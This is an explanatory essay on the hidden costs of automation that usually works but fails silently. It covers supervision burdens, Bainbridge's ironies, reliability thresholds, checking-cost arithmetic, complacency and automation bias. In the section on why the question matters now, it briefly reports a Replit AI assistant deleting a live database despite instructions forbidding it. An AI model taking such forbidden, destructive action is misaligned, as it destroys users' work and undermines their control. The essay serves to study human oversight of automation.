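# The costs of automation that usually works but sometimes fails, compared with dependable automation

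## Dependable automation, occasional failures and the people who supervise

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did or could do. It is dependable if it works throughout a stated set of conditions, or signals in time that it cannot, so that nobody needs to watch it continuously. Other automated systems usually do the task correctly but occasionally fail without warning, so a person has to watch for failures and correct them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since at least the 1980s that this supervision has drawbacks of its own, and that a system's success rate is a poor guide to how serious they are.

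Suppose a clerk has to enter the amounts from 100 paper invoices into a payment system. By hand, the clerk reads each invoice and types the figure, making an occasional mistake. A scanning program gets 95 of the amounts right but fills in wrong, plausible figures for the other five. Because the wrong entries look like the right ones, a clerk who wants every payment to be correct has to check all 100 against the invoices, which is a good part of the work of typing them. If the program left those five fields blank instead, the clerk would only have to type five numbers.

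The two programs have the same reliability, which is the share of cases in which an automated system gives the right output or action. They differ in predictability, which is how well a person can tell in advance which cases the system will get wrong. The clerk can see exactly which fields one program left blank, but knows at best that the other entered about five plausible wrong figures, without knowing where they are.

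A silent failure is one the system neither detects nor reports, such as a wrong figure entered without warning. If the clerk spots the error, correcting it takes a few seconds. If neither the program nor the clerk corrects it in time, it becomes an uncaught failure and somebody receives the wrong payment. A clerk who finds four of the five errors in every 100 payments lets one wrong payment through, so the rate of wrong payments depends on the clerk's checking as much as on the program. The program saves work only if checking a figure takes less time than typing it.

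### What makes failures predictable

A system's failures can be predictable even when it gives no warning of them. Suppose the first program misreads every handwritten invoice and no others, still without warning. After a week the clerk would have noticed the pattern and would type those invoices in personally.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Its example is a program that advises a doctor on whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient scheme. If the program errs for every young patient with low blood pressure and for nobody else, the doctor can learn the rule and override the advice. The rule is harder to learn if the program is right about a tenth of those patients, or if it also errs for older patients with high blood pressure.

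To test this, the researchers had online workers play an assembly-line game in which an AI judged whether objects were defective. Workers earned four cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost sixteen for accepting a wrong one. The researchers had generated the right answers at random, so workers could learn when to distrust the AI but not how to judge the objects themselves. They got better at this with practice, and they earned more when a single condition (say, red and square) covered all the AI's errors than when it took two. One worker first blamed only small red circles and took about half the game to work out that the AI failed on small circles of any colour. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spam, so the results probably overstate the average person's ability to learn such rules.

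Knowing the rule behind a system's failures can help a person prevent them, as well as decide when to override. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted faults in AIs that fought alongside human players in a combat game. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. A player who understood this could first lure the enemies out of that quadrant. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that people can't understand.

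The clerk's two programs have the same accuracy score, which hides the difference between them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks using files, websites and other software. (They use "reliability" more broadly, to also cover consistency, robustness and the severity of failures.) They assess predictability from the confidence an agent assigns to each task, and they distinguish calibration from discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the tasks it marks as 80 percent certain succeed. It discriminates well if, given one success and one failure, it usually assigned higher confidence to the success.

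The clerk needs discrimination, meaning confidence scores that distinguish the correct invoices from the errors. A program that attached 95 percent confidence to each of the 100 invoices would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the five errors. Rabanser and colleagues' summary score for predictability takes the squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), averages it over all tasks and subtracts the result from 1. This program would score 0.9525, while one that gave full confidence to the 95 correct invoices and zero to the five errors would score 1. A difference of less than 0.05 in the score can therefore mean that the clerk checks five entries instead of 100.

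Rabanser and colleagues also prefer a system whose failures people can foresee, even to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That preference is hard to dispute when the two systems are equally reliable, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Most clerks would rather put up with one random error in a million invoices than use a program that failed on every handwritten one.

### Supervising, doing and riding along

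An automated car can signal that the human must resume driving by sending a takeover request, but only if its software detects the problem. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, point out that some faults damage both the driving and the self-monitoring. For instance, a car may lose track of a lane boundary and start following another marking on the road without any alert, so the driver has to notice the drift unaided. Some silent failures are smaller. *Under pressure*, a study of screen failures and cyberattacks in a simulated automated car, cites a recall of Teslas whose turn signals sometimes failed to come on in automated mode, with no notice to the user.

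People supervise automation because of failures like these. *Automation*, a textbook chapter on how people interact with automated systems, explains that users need to understand how to delegate a task, supervise its execution and intervene if needed. A driver using steering assistance switches it on, watches the road and how the car responds to it, and takes the wheel if the car responds wrongly. The driver must therefore have some idea of what the car should be doing at each moment. This takes a fair part of the mental work of driving, but the driver is no longer doing the steering that normally helps them stay focused on it.

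Someone driving by hand constantly makes small corrections and feels the result of each one. A passenger gets no such feedback but has no duty to act. A driver supervising automation is as inactive as a passenger but is still responsible for the driving. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. The SAE levels, the standard scale of driving automation, depend largely on whether the human has a duty to watch.

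*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on people and automation, notes that people who know a system will report critical situations properly can stop monitoring the details and get on with other tasks. They can do this because they expect a warning, so they lose the benefit if the system sometimes fails to give one.

### Bainbridge's argument

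*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why the supervisor's job is hard. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and it has influenced much of the later work on supervised automation.

In Bainbridge's account, the designer may regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever can be automated. (Bainbridge thinks designers' own mistakes can also be a major source of operating problems, though she admits that the people who have collected figures on this are reluctant to publish them.) The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These are mostly checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

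Taking over from automation is harder than ordinary manual control. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator steps in, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average and less busy. But physical skills fade without use. A formerly expert operator may make the process swing around its target value, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or clumsy handling is causing the swings. The operator also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observes that people who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, which an operator taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

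Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950, from which she concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because the plant installed the computer to make certain decisions faster or better than a person, and an operator who could check those decisions as they happened would hardly need the computer.

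Together, these premises mean that the operator who must handle a rare emergency is poorly prepared for it after long periods of uneventful monitoring. Better automation makes emergencies rarer, which leaves the operator even less prepared. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony.

The paper reports no experiment of its own, so its premises are only as good as the studies behind them. "Impossible" is a strong word for a claim based on laboratory studies of people watching displays. Bainbridge also limits the argument's range herself. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would make it automatic, so nobody needs to take over. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are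 unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The ironies apply to processes between these cases, such as flying an aircraft, that cannot simply be stopped but leave a person some time to act.

Bainbridge's best-known design advice is that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it from the operator until the situation is beyond control. For this reason she rejects "graceful degradation", a gradual loss of performance, as an aim for computers. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on aviation and automotive practice, instead count graceful degradation as a mark of a robust system. The two views can be reconciled if the system makes its decline visible, because the supervisor then has time to respond.

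*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Bainbridge's own profession. Human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures, design and more automation, although few of these remedies would work without people's ability to adapt. Bainbridge had already noticed one case of this, in which companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

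### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with what designers do to operators. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley offered a vocabulary that covers what both sides do.

*Use* means voluntarily switching automation on or off. For example, a driver uses cruise control by setting it on an empty motorway and cancelling it when traffic builds up.

*Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or to make biased decisions. For example, someone who trusts a spelling checker may send off a job application without rereading it, and find later that it said "manger" instead of "manager". In a more serious case, described by Lee and See (2004) in *Trust in Automation*, the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

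*Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. For example, people take the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who ignore how rare the real event is. If a kitchen catches fire on one evening in 10,000 and the alarm sounds on 1 percent of the harmless evenings, the household will hear about 100 false alarms for every fire. Disuse happens at work too. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

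Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the human's role becomes a by-product. For example, a supermarket might replace its cashiers with self-checkout machines and keep one employee to clear the error messages. That employee's job consists of the tasks left over from automation, which is the problem Bainbridge complained about. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so an operator who stops checking the system or switches it off may be reacting to a decision that designers or managers made.

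The labels need care because "misuse" sounds like a judgment of the user, and one bad outcome does not establish misuse. Lee and See note that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong result. A clerk who skips a check on a two-pound invoice, for example, may have judged well.

### Why the question matters now

When Bainbridge wrote, the people supervising automation were mostly trained operators and pilots. Driver assistance is now common in new cars, so people with an ordinary licence supervise a machine at motorway speed. AI systems do much skilled work correctly, such as modifying code and managing databases, but not all of it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability, including the burden of checking the output, was the most common concern about AI. They also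 recount how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as typical of agents, in that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a user's experience of the harmless ones is a poor guide to how serious a failure can be. In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI tutors, whose supervisors are students who often cannot tell that an explanation is wrong.

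## When an aid that sometimes fails costs more than it saves

The time spent checking a program's output and the cost of the errors that slip through can together outweigh the work the program saves. A rough sum needs five quantities: the aid's reliability p, the cost m of doing a case by hand, the cost v of checking a case, the chance d that a check catches a failure, and the cost F of an uncaught failure. If someone checks every case and redoes the failures they find, a case costs on average

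v + (1 − p) × [d × m + (1 − d) × F]

The checker spends v on every case, including those the aid gets right. In the share 1 − p of cases where the aid fails, the checker either catches the failure and spends m doing the case by hand, or misses it, which leads to a loss of F. The aid is worth using if the average total per case is less than m.

Suppose an office has 1,000 expense claims. Processing a claim by hand takes 10 minutes, checking one takes 4 minutes, and sorting out a wrong payment later takes 200 minutes. The office buys a program that gets 95 percent of the claims right and 50 wrong.

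| How the office works | Minutes for 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 10,000 |
| Failures confined to a known class, which the clerk does by hand | 500 |
| Unmarked failures, no checking | 10,000 |
| Unmarked failures, checks catch all of them | 4,500 |
| Unmarked failures, checks catch 70 percent | 7,350 |

If the program fails only on claims in foreign currencies, the clerk does those 50 by hand and leaves the rest to the program. If the failed claims look like the others and nobody checks, the 50 wrong payments take up exactly as much time as the program saved. Checking that catches every failure takes 4,000 minutes, plus 500 to redo the failed claims. A clerk who catches 70 percent of the failures redoes 35 claims and misses 15, which take up 3,000 minutes.

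With 70 percent checking, the program breaks even at a reliability of about 0.91. A program that got nine claims in ten right would leave the office worse off than no program at all. With perfect checking, the break-even point would be 0.40. (In practice d tends to fall as p rises, because people check less carefully when they rarely find anything.)

Predictability can therefore matter as much as reliability. If a program could handle only 30 percent of the claims, but the clerk could recognise its failures in advance, the work would take 7,000 minutes, less than with the 95 percent program and 70 percent checking. Real failures are seldom so easy to predict, but some imprecision is tolerable. If the known class held 100 claims and only half of them were failures, the clerk would spend 1,000 minutes on the class instead of the 500 needed for the failures alone. Failures outside the class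 take more time because nobody is looking for them, and ten of those would add about 2,000 minutes.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, argues that what matters commercially is the share of output a person must still inspect. One model in its tests scored 0.927 across all the office tasks but only 0.319 on reconciliation, which included working out by how much a statement failed to match. A firm that knew this could leave reconciliation to its staff, but with only the overall score it would have to check everything or accept a lot of bad reconciliations.

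### When people make mistakes too

The calculation so far assumes that people working by hand never make mistakes, which makes manual work look better than it is. Suppose the clerk gets 2 percent of claims wrong and nobody notices. A claim done by hand then takes 14 minutes on average, because each one carries a 2 percent chance of a 200-minute problem. The checked program takes 7,490 minutes, compared with 14,000 by hand, and its break-even reliability falls from 0.91 to about 0.86. If the clerk made as many mistakes as the program, using the program without any checking would be better than working by hand, because the office would make the same number of wrong payments with less labour.

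*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes human error in a similar model. In its illustration, the worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent, but the AI costs almost nothing to run. The institution also has more at stake than the worker. In the office example, a clerk who checks lightly saves time, but somebody else may have to sort out the wrong payments, so the clerk can gain while the office loses.

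### How long to spend on a check

A longer check catches more failures, so d depends on v. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of having found an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In the expenses example, a four-minute check that catches 70 percent of failures implies a κ of about 3.3 minutes. The best possible check then lasts about 3.5 minutes, catches 65 percent of failures and brings the total to about 7,310 minutes. The clerk's total was already within 1 percent of this, so telling the clerk to be more careful would not help.

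More surprisingly, Lijo also derives that workers who know the aid's true error rate and check for the ideal length of time let errors through at the same rate, κ/(F − m), however good the aid is, until it is good enough that they should not check it at all. In the example this rate is about 1.7 percent. If the program's error rate fell from 10 percent to 5 percent, the clerk would spend less time on each claim, but just as many wrong payments would go out. The exact result depends on the search formula, and the rate drifted when Lijo tried other detection curves.

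The clerk should stop checking a program's work once it errs on fewer than 1.7 percent of claims, but someone first has to establish that its error rate is that low. By Lijo's method, being 95 percent confident of this requires auditing about 170 claims and finding no errors. A program that erred on 1 percent of claims would be good enough, but would have only an 18 percent chance of passing that test.

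Workers who trust an aid too much overestimate how much time it saves. Lijo gives an example in which an error takes five minutes to find and wastes ten hours if missed. A worker who thinks the aid errs a tenth as often as it does will appear to save about 12 minutes a task, but will lose 33.5 minutes once the extra missed errors are counted. This holds if the aid errs on more than about 8.5 percent of tasks. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, instead of none.

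Checking also limits how much time even a perfect aid can save. In the expenses example, an office that spends four minutes checking every claim can never process claims more than two and a half times as fast as it would by hand. OpenAI announced that AI models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo calculates from the benchmark's figures that review time alone would limit GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times the experts' speed.

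### The 0.70 crossover

Wickens and Dixon's *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) pools 35 data points from 20 experimental studies of diagnostic aids, which tell the user whether something is the case, such as whether an engine has failed. (Later papers count the studies as 16 or 22.) The benefit of an aid rose linearly with its reliability, and below a reliability of about 0.70, people tended to do worse with the aid than with none.

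According to *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), Wickens and Dixon got the figure by scoring each comparison and fitting a straight line to the scores. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2, where a study had several levels of reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

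The 0.70 figure is an average from experiments in which participants could see all the raw data the aid used and knew from training or instructions that it was imperfect. A driver or office worker may have neither advantage. The scores also don't account for how serious an error would be outside the laboratory, and they count every statistically significant benefit the same, whatever its size. The cost formula doesn't give 0.70 as a general threshold. In the expenses example, the break-even point is 0.40, 0.91 or 0.95, depending on whether the checks are perfect, middling or absent.

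Rein and colleagues redid the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because they lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, and added three others. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the crossover was 0.65. This supports the earlier result only weakly, because the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72 and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in benefit. In one study, people searching a display did far better with an aid that was right 67 percent of the time than without one.

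Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group using similar flight simulations. Without those two, there would be no basis for estimating the reliability below which an aid hurts performance. It seems fair to conclude that more reliable aids generally help more and that unreliable ones can do harm, but the evidence for any particular threshold is weak.

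Whether a system is above or below a threshold can depend on how its reliability is calculated. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to display more widely. When they gave it credit for not issuing warnings about a large set of aircraft pairs that never came into conflict, its reliability was above the threshold's whole confidence interval. When they gave no credit for the absence of warnings, the same program's reliability was below the whole interval.

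### A direct test, and why people keep using bad aids

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tested alarms with reliabilities above and below 70 percent. In a flight simulation, 65 engineering students had to keep a moving cursor centred while managing fuel and watching four engine gauges. Some students watched the gauges unaided. The others had an alarm that missed between one and five of every 16 malfunctions, which made it between 93.75 and 68.75 percent reliable.

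Even with the worst alarm, students and alarm together caught more gauge malfunctions than unaided students did. But students with that alarm looked at the gauges as much as the unaided group, so it saved them no attention. They also started as the best group on the cursor task but ended up level with the others, who had improved. Onnasch and colleagues take this as partial support for a cutoff around 70 percent. With 13 students in each group, some of this group's early lead may have been luck.

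An aid can be worse than nothing even when its users can see the same data and are free to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that people may keep depending on an aid below the reliability threshold, which they put at around 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it.

Not knowing how bad the aid is can be at most part of the reason people do worse with it. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some of them had a spoken alert that was right on 60 percent of trials. They knew which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen showed whether their own answer was right. On average, they still did worse than unaided students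 on both tasks. False alarms did more harm than misses.

An unreliable aid also creates work for people who distrust it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people verify an aid's recommendations more often when it performs worse. This is sensible, but it means that they spend more effort on checking as the aid becomes less useful. An alert also interrupts whatever its user was doing, and someone doing two things at once can't easily judge whether checking a gauge is worth the effort.

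A good aid can also help less than it should because people rely on it too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid that would be right about 93 percent of the time if it favoured neither answer, and it gave them an estimate of its certainty. They did little better than the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled, apparently because they underused the aid.

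### Workload

People do the manual task worse when they are busy, so a good aid helps them more. But they also have less attention to spare for catching the aid's failures.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, look for targets and watch for system failures. Some had alerts that were right 60 percent of the time. In quiet periods every group caught every failure, but pilots with these alerts reacted in about three seconds, compared with seven for unaided pilots. So the alerts helped at those times, even though their reliability was well below the supposed threshold.

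Unaided pilots caught 92 percent of the failures that occurred while they were busy inspecting a target. Pilots whose alerts tended to miss failures caught 58 percent, and those whose alerts tended to be false alarms caught 42 percent. Each pilot encountered only about ten failures, so the percentages are imprecise, but the differences are large. Designers often add alerts to help people who are too busy to watch the gauges, but these alerts caused busy pilots to miss more failures.

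### Rare but severe failures

Failures differ in how much time they waste, which a single value for F doesn't show. In the expenses example, with 70 percent checking, the program saves time overall as long as an uncaught failure wastes less than about 377 minutes on average. Suppose one uncaught failure in 500 wastes 100,000 minutes, or roughly ten months of one person's working time, and the rest still waste 200. The average rises to about 400 minutes, and using the program takes slightly more time than working by hand.

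The office would probably not notice. The program makes a disastrous error on one claim in 10,000, so after processing 1,000 claims the clerk has a 90 percent chance of never having encountered one. The clerk's experience would then suggest that the program saves more than a quarter of the work.

Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, describe the same imbalance in AI agents that can change records. The benefits build up gradually over many successes, but a deleted database is a sudden loss that is hard to reverse. They conclude that higher average reliability does not affect adoption as long as a catastrophe remains plausible. This would be too strong as a claim about costs, because halving the chance of a disaster halves its expected cost.

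### Failures that come together

If all 50 of the program's failures fell in the same week, the expected time lost would be the same, as long as each wrong payment still took 200 minutes to sort out. Clustering can also save time. Suppose the claims arrive in 20 batches of 50 and the program gets one whole batch wrong. The clerk could check two claims from each batch and redo the batch if either was wrong. Even if each check catches only 70 percent of failures, the expected total is about 1,500 minutes, compared with 7,350 for checking every claim when the failures are scattered. The clerk would still have a 9 percent chance of missing the bad batch and sending out 50 wrong payments.

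Failures with a common cause do more damage when the office relies on a second check. The office might buy another program to check the first, with each erring on 5 percent of claims. If their errors were independent, both would fail on only two or three claims in 1,000. If both misread the same smudged receipts, all 50 errors in 1,000 claims could get through. The clerk may well struggle with smudged receipts too, in which case the clerk's real d is lower than a test with randomly planted errors would suggest.

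Errors also accumulate when each step builds on the one before. A task of 16 steps, each 95 percent reliable, succeeds only 44 percent of the time if the errors are independent. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models where users should check an AI agent's work during a 16-step task. In its model, users should check after nearly every step when each step is 70 percent reliable or worse, because redoing work built on an early mistake is worse than the interruptions.

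### When the reviewers are the bottleneck

The formula also assumes that somebody is free to check. A team of reviewers can handle only so many cases an hour, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that, for AI-written code, this capacity does not grow just because the agents produce more. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models such a team supervising software whose reliability changes over time.

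In their model, tasks arrive at random and the software gives each one a risk score. A controller lets the software decide the task or sends it to a queue for human review. The software switches between a stable state and one or more "drift" states, in which the same risk score means a higher expected cost of error. The best rule is to send a task to a person when the expected cost of an automated error is at least the cost of a review plus the cost of the delay the task adds to the queue.

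The cutoff for human review therefore changes. As the queue grows, the controller should let the software handle riskier tasks, because each review delays more work. When the software drifts, the controller should send more tasks to people if the added risk from drift outweighs the added congestion from review. These two adjustments conflict because a drifting system lengthens the queue just when its output most needs checking.

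If the tasks too risky to automate arrive faster, on average, than the reviewers can clear them, no cutoff for automation is both safe and sustainable. Unless the organisation hires more reviewers or turns work away, it must either let the queue grow without limit or automate tasks it considers unsafe.

Wang and Rachev illustrate this with a simulated content moderation service that receives ten items a minute. Five reviewers each handle 1.2 items a minute, or six in total, although the paper gives the total as 7.5. If the controller ignored delays and compared only the cost of an error with the cost of a review, it would send the reviewers about 6.6 items a minute in the stable state and 8 during drift.

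The simulation compared three rules:

| Rule | Average cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Cutoff adjusts to the queue only | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Cutoff adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Nearly all the savings come from accounting for the queue. Knowing about the drift cuts the cost by less than 4 percent more, although it removes almost half of the remaining severe errors. The fixed cutoff may be an unusually weak baseline. Wang and Rachev say it causes massive queues, but its average queue in their results is only 0.22 items, which suggests it was sending people far too few.

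The best rule depends on detecting drift in the software as soon as it starts, so it would lose much of its advantage if the drift went unnoticed. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue. Wang and Rachev acknowledge that tired reviewers might become slower or less accurate as work piles up. Sending them more tasks during a drift would then catch fewer errors than the model predicts.

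## Why people stop checking automation that almost always works

In the expenses example, the clerk's chance of catching a failure was fixed, but in practice it tends to fall as the program improves. A clerk who spends four minutes on each check finds an error about once every 80 minutes if the program gets 95 percent of claims right, but only about once every 33 hours, or 500 checks, if it gets 99.8 percent right.

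Those checks take attention the clerk could give to other work, such as a supplier's emails. A check that finds nothing has no visible benefit, while skipping it immediately saves four minutes and rarely does harm. The clerk learns from experience that skipping is safe and starts to glance at claims instead of reading them. When the program then makes an error, the clerk misses it. If nobody complains about the wrong payment, the clerk never hears of it and has no reason to start checking again.

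Checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes call for is usually called complacency. Simple learning may be enough to produce it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces the effect with a computer model that treats the mind as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The model has no self-satisfaction or other character flaw, although the word "complacency" suggests one. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review of the research, quotes a definition from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that begins with "self-satisfaction".

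Pilots' own reports suggest that other tasks also keep them from checking automation. Gawron describes an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the most common way of losing track of the situation. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972 after losing height while its crew were busy with a landing-gear light.

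### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they call the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people each spent four 30-minute sessions at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored four gauges.

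*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the experiment with all three tasks, which had 24 participants. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. If the automation detected this, a red light came on and the fault was gone within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

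The automation always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) for some participants and always caught 9 (56.25 percent) for others. For the rest, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. All the groups started out catching roughly the same share of the automation's failures, but they soon diverged. By the fifth ten-minute block, people with the alternating automation were catching more than 80 percent of its failures, while those with constant automation still caught few. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, leaving participants to check the gauges themselves. Those who had used constant automation improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

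When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant. Boredom with the gauges therefore can't be the whole explanation, because people with nothing else to do should have been the most bored. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge's point about the limits of attention, or *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary which argues that perfect vigilance is impossible, because the test was much easier than real monitoring. The sessions lasted only half an hour and the automation failed at least twice every ten minutes, while a control room operator may wait months for a failure.

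"Constant reliability" here means that the automation failed at a steady rate, not that anyone could depend on it. In every condition it missed some faults silently, leaving the "OK" light on, and nobody could predict which ones. The experiment suggests that people stop looking sooner when a system's failure rate never changes. It compared only undependable systems, so it doesn't show that erratic systems are safer than dependable ones.

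### Errors of omission and commission

The participants in that experiment made errors of omission, meaning they missed problems that the automation had not flagged. Following an aid's wrong advice is an error of commission. Both are forms of automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for this bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by comparing people who had a very reliable but imperfect aid with people who had none.

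Eighty student volunteers took part in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The other half, who had only the instruments, performed better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the aided students' response rate did not come close to theirs. But *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA study by Skitka, found that people did modestly better with the aid on events where it made no error. The study also compared identical events with and without the aid, and concluded that the aid caused the failures to respond, because people without it did not show the same tendency.

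Adding a second person does not seem to solve the problem. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had missed and to follow its wrong directions.

Someone who follows wrong advice from an automated aid may not have looked at the evidence, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe earlier experiments that tried to tell these cases apart. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21 percent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 percent in another. Most of those who followed it had not checked every reading needed to verify it, and people who had never seen the aid fail were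 especially likely to skip readings. Few of the participants who checked everything followed the wrong diagnosis. Most of these errors of commission were therefore failures to check, like the errors of omission.

Manzey and colleagues ran two further experiments on the same kind of task, the first with 56 engineering students. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers could see which readings each participant checked. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify. Participants' checks were incomplete when the aid only diagnosed the fault, when it also recommended a repair, and when it carried out the repair after they approved it.

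In the second experiment, some people opened the right readings and still followed the aid's wrong advice. Some of them saw that a reading contradicted the aid but discounted the reading. Others seem to have looked at the number without taking it in. A record that a clerk opened all 100 invoices is therefore poor evidence that the clerk compared the amounts.

### Doing more of the job

Automated aids differ in how much of a job they do, as well as in how reliable they are. Some only analyse information, while others also recommend an action or carry one out. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by much the same team. It found that having automation do more of the job helps while everything works but hurts after a failure. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees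 fall harder.

The meta-analysis measured these relationships with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

| As automation does more of the task | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | −0.24 |

The correlations measure how consistently performance changed with the degree of automation, not the size of the changes. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found that more automation made it worse. The correlations were much stronger in the six experiments that compared aids supplying information with aids that also chose or carried out actions, at 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people who still choose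 the actions have to keep track of the situation to do so.

Most participants in these experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the effect among expert operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test, because the automation, which guided operators through procedures, kept working while a valve in the plant failed. They also note that the study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer each criticism and keep their sceptical conclusion.

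The point about the valve seems right, because an experiment in which the automation never fails can't show how people cope when it does. But this leaves the effect untested among experts rather than confirmed, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call its relevance to real workplaces an open question.

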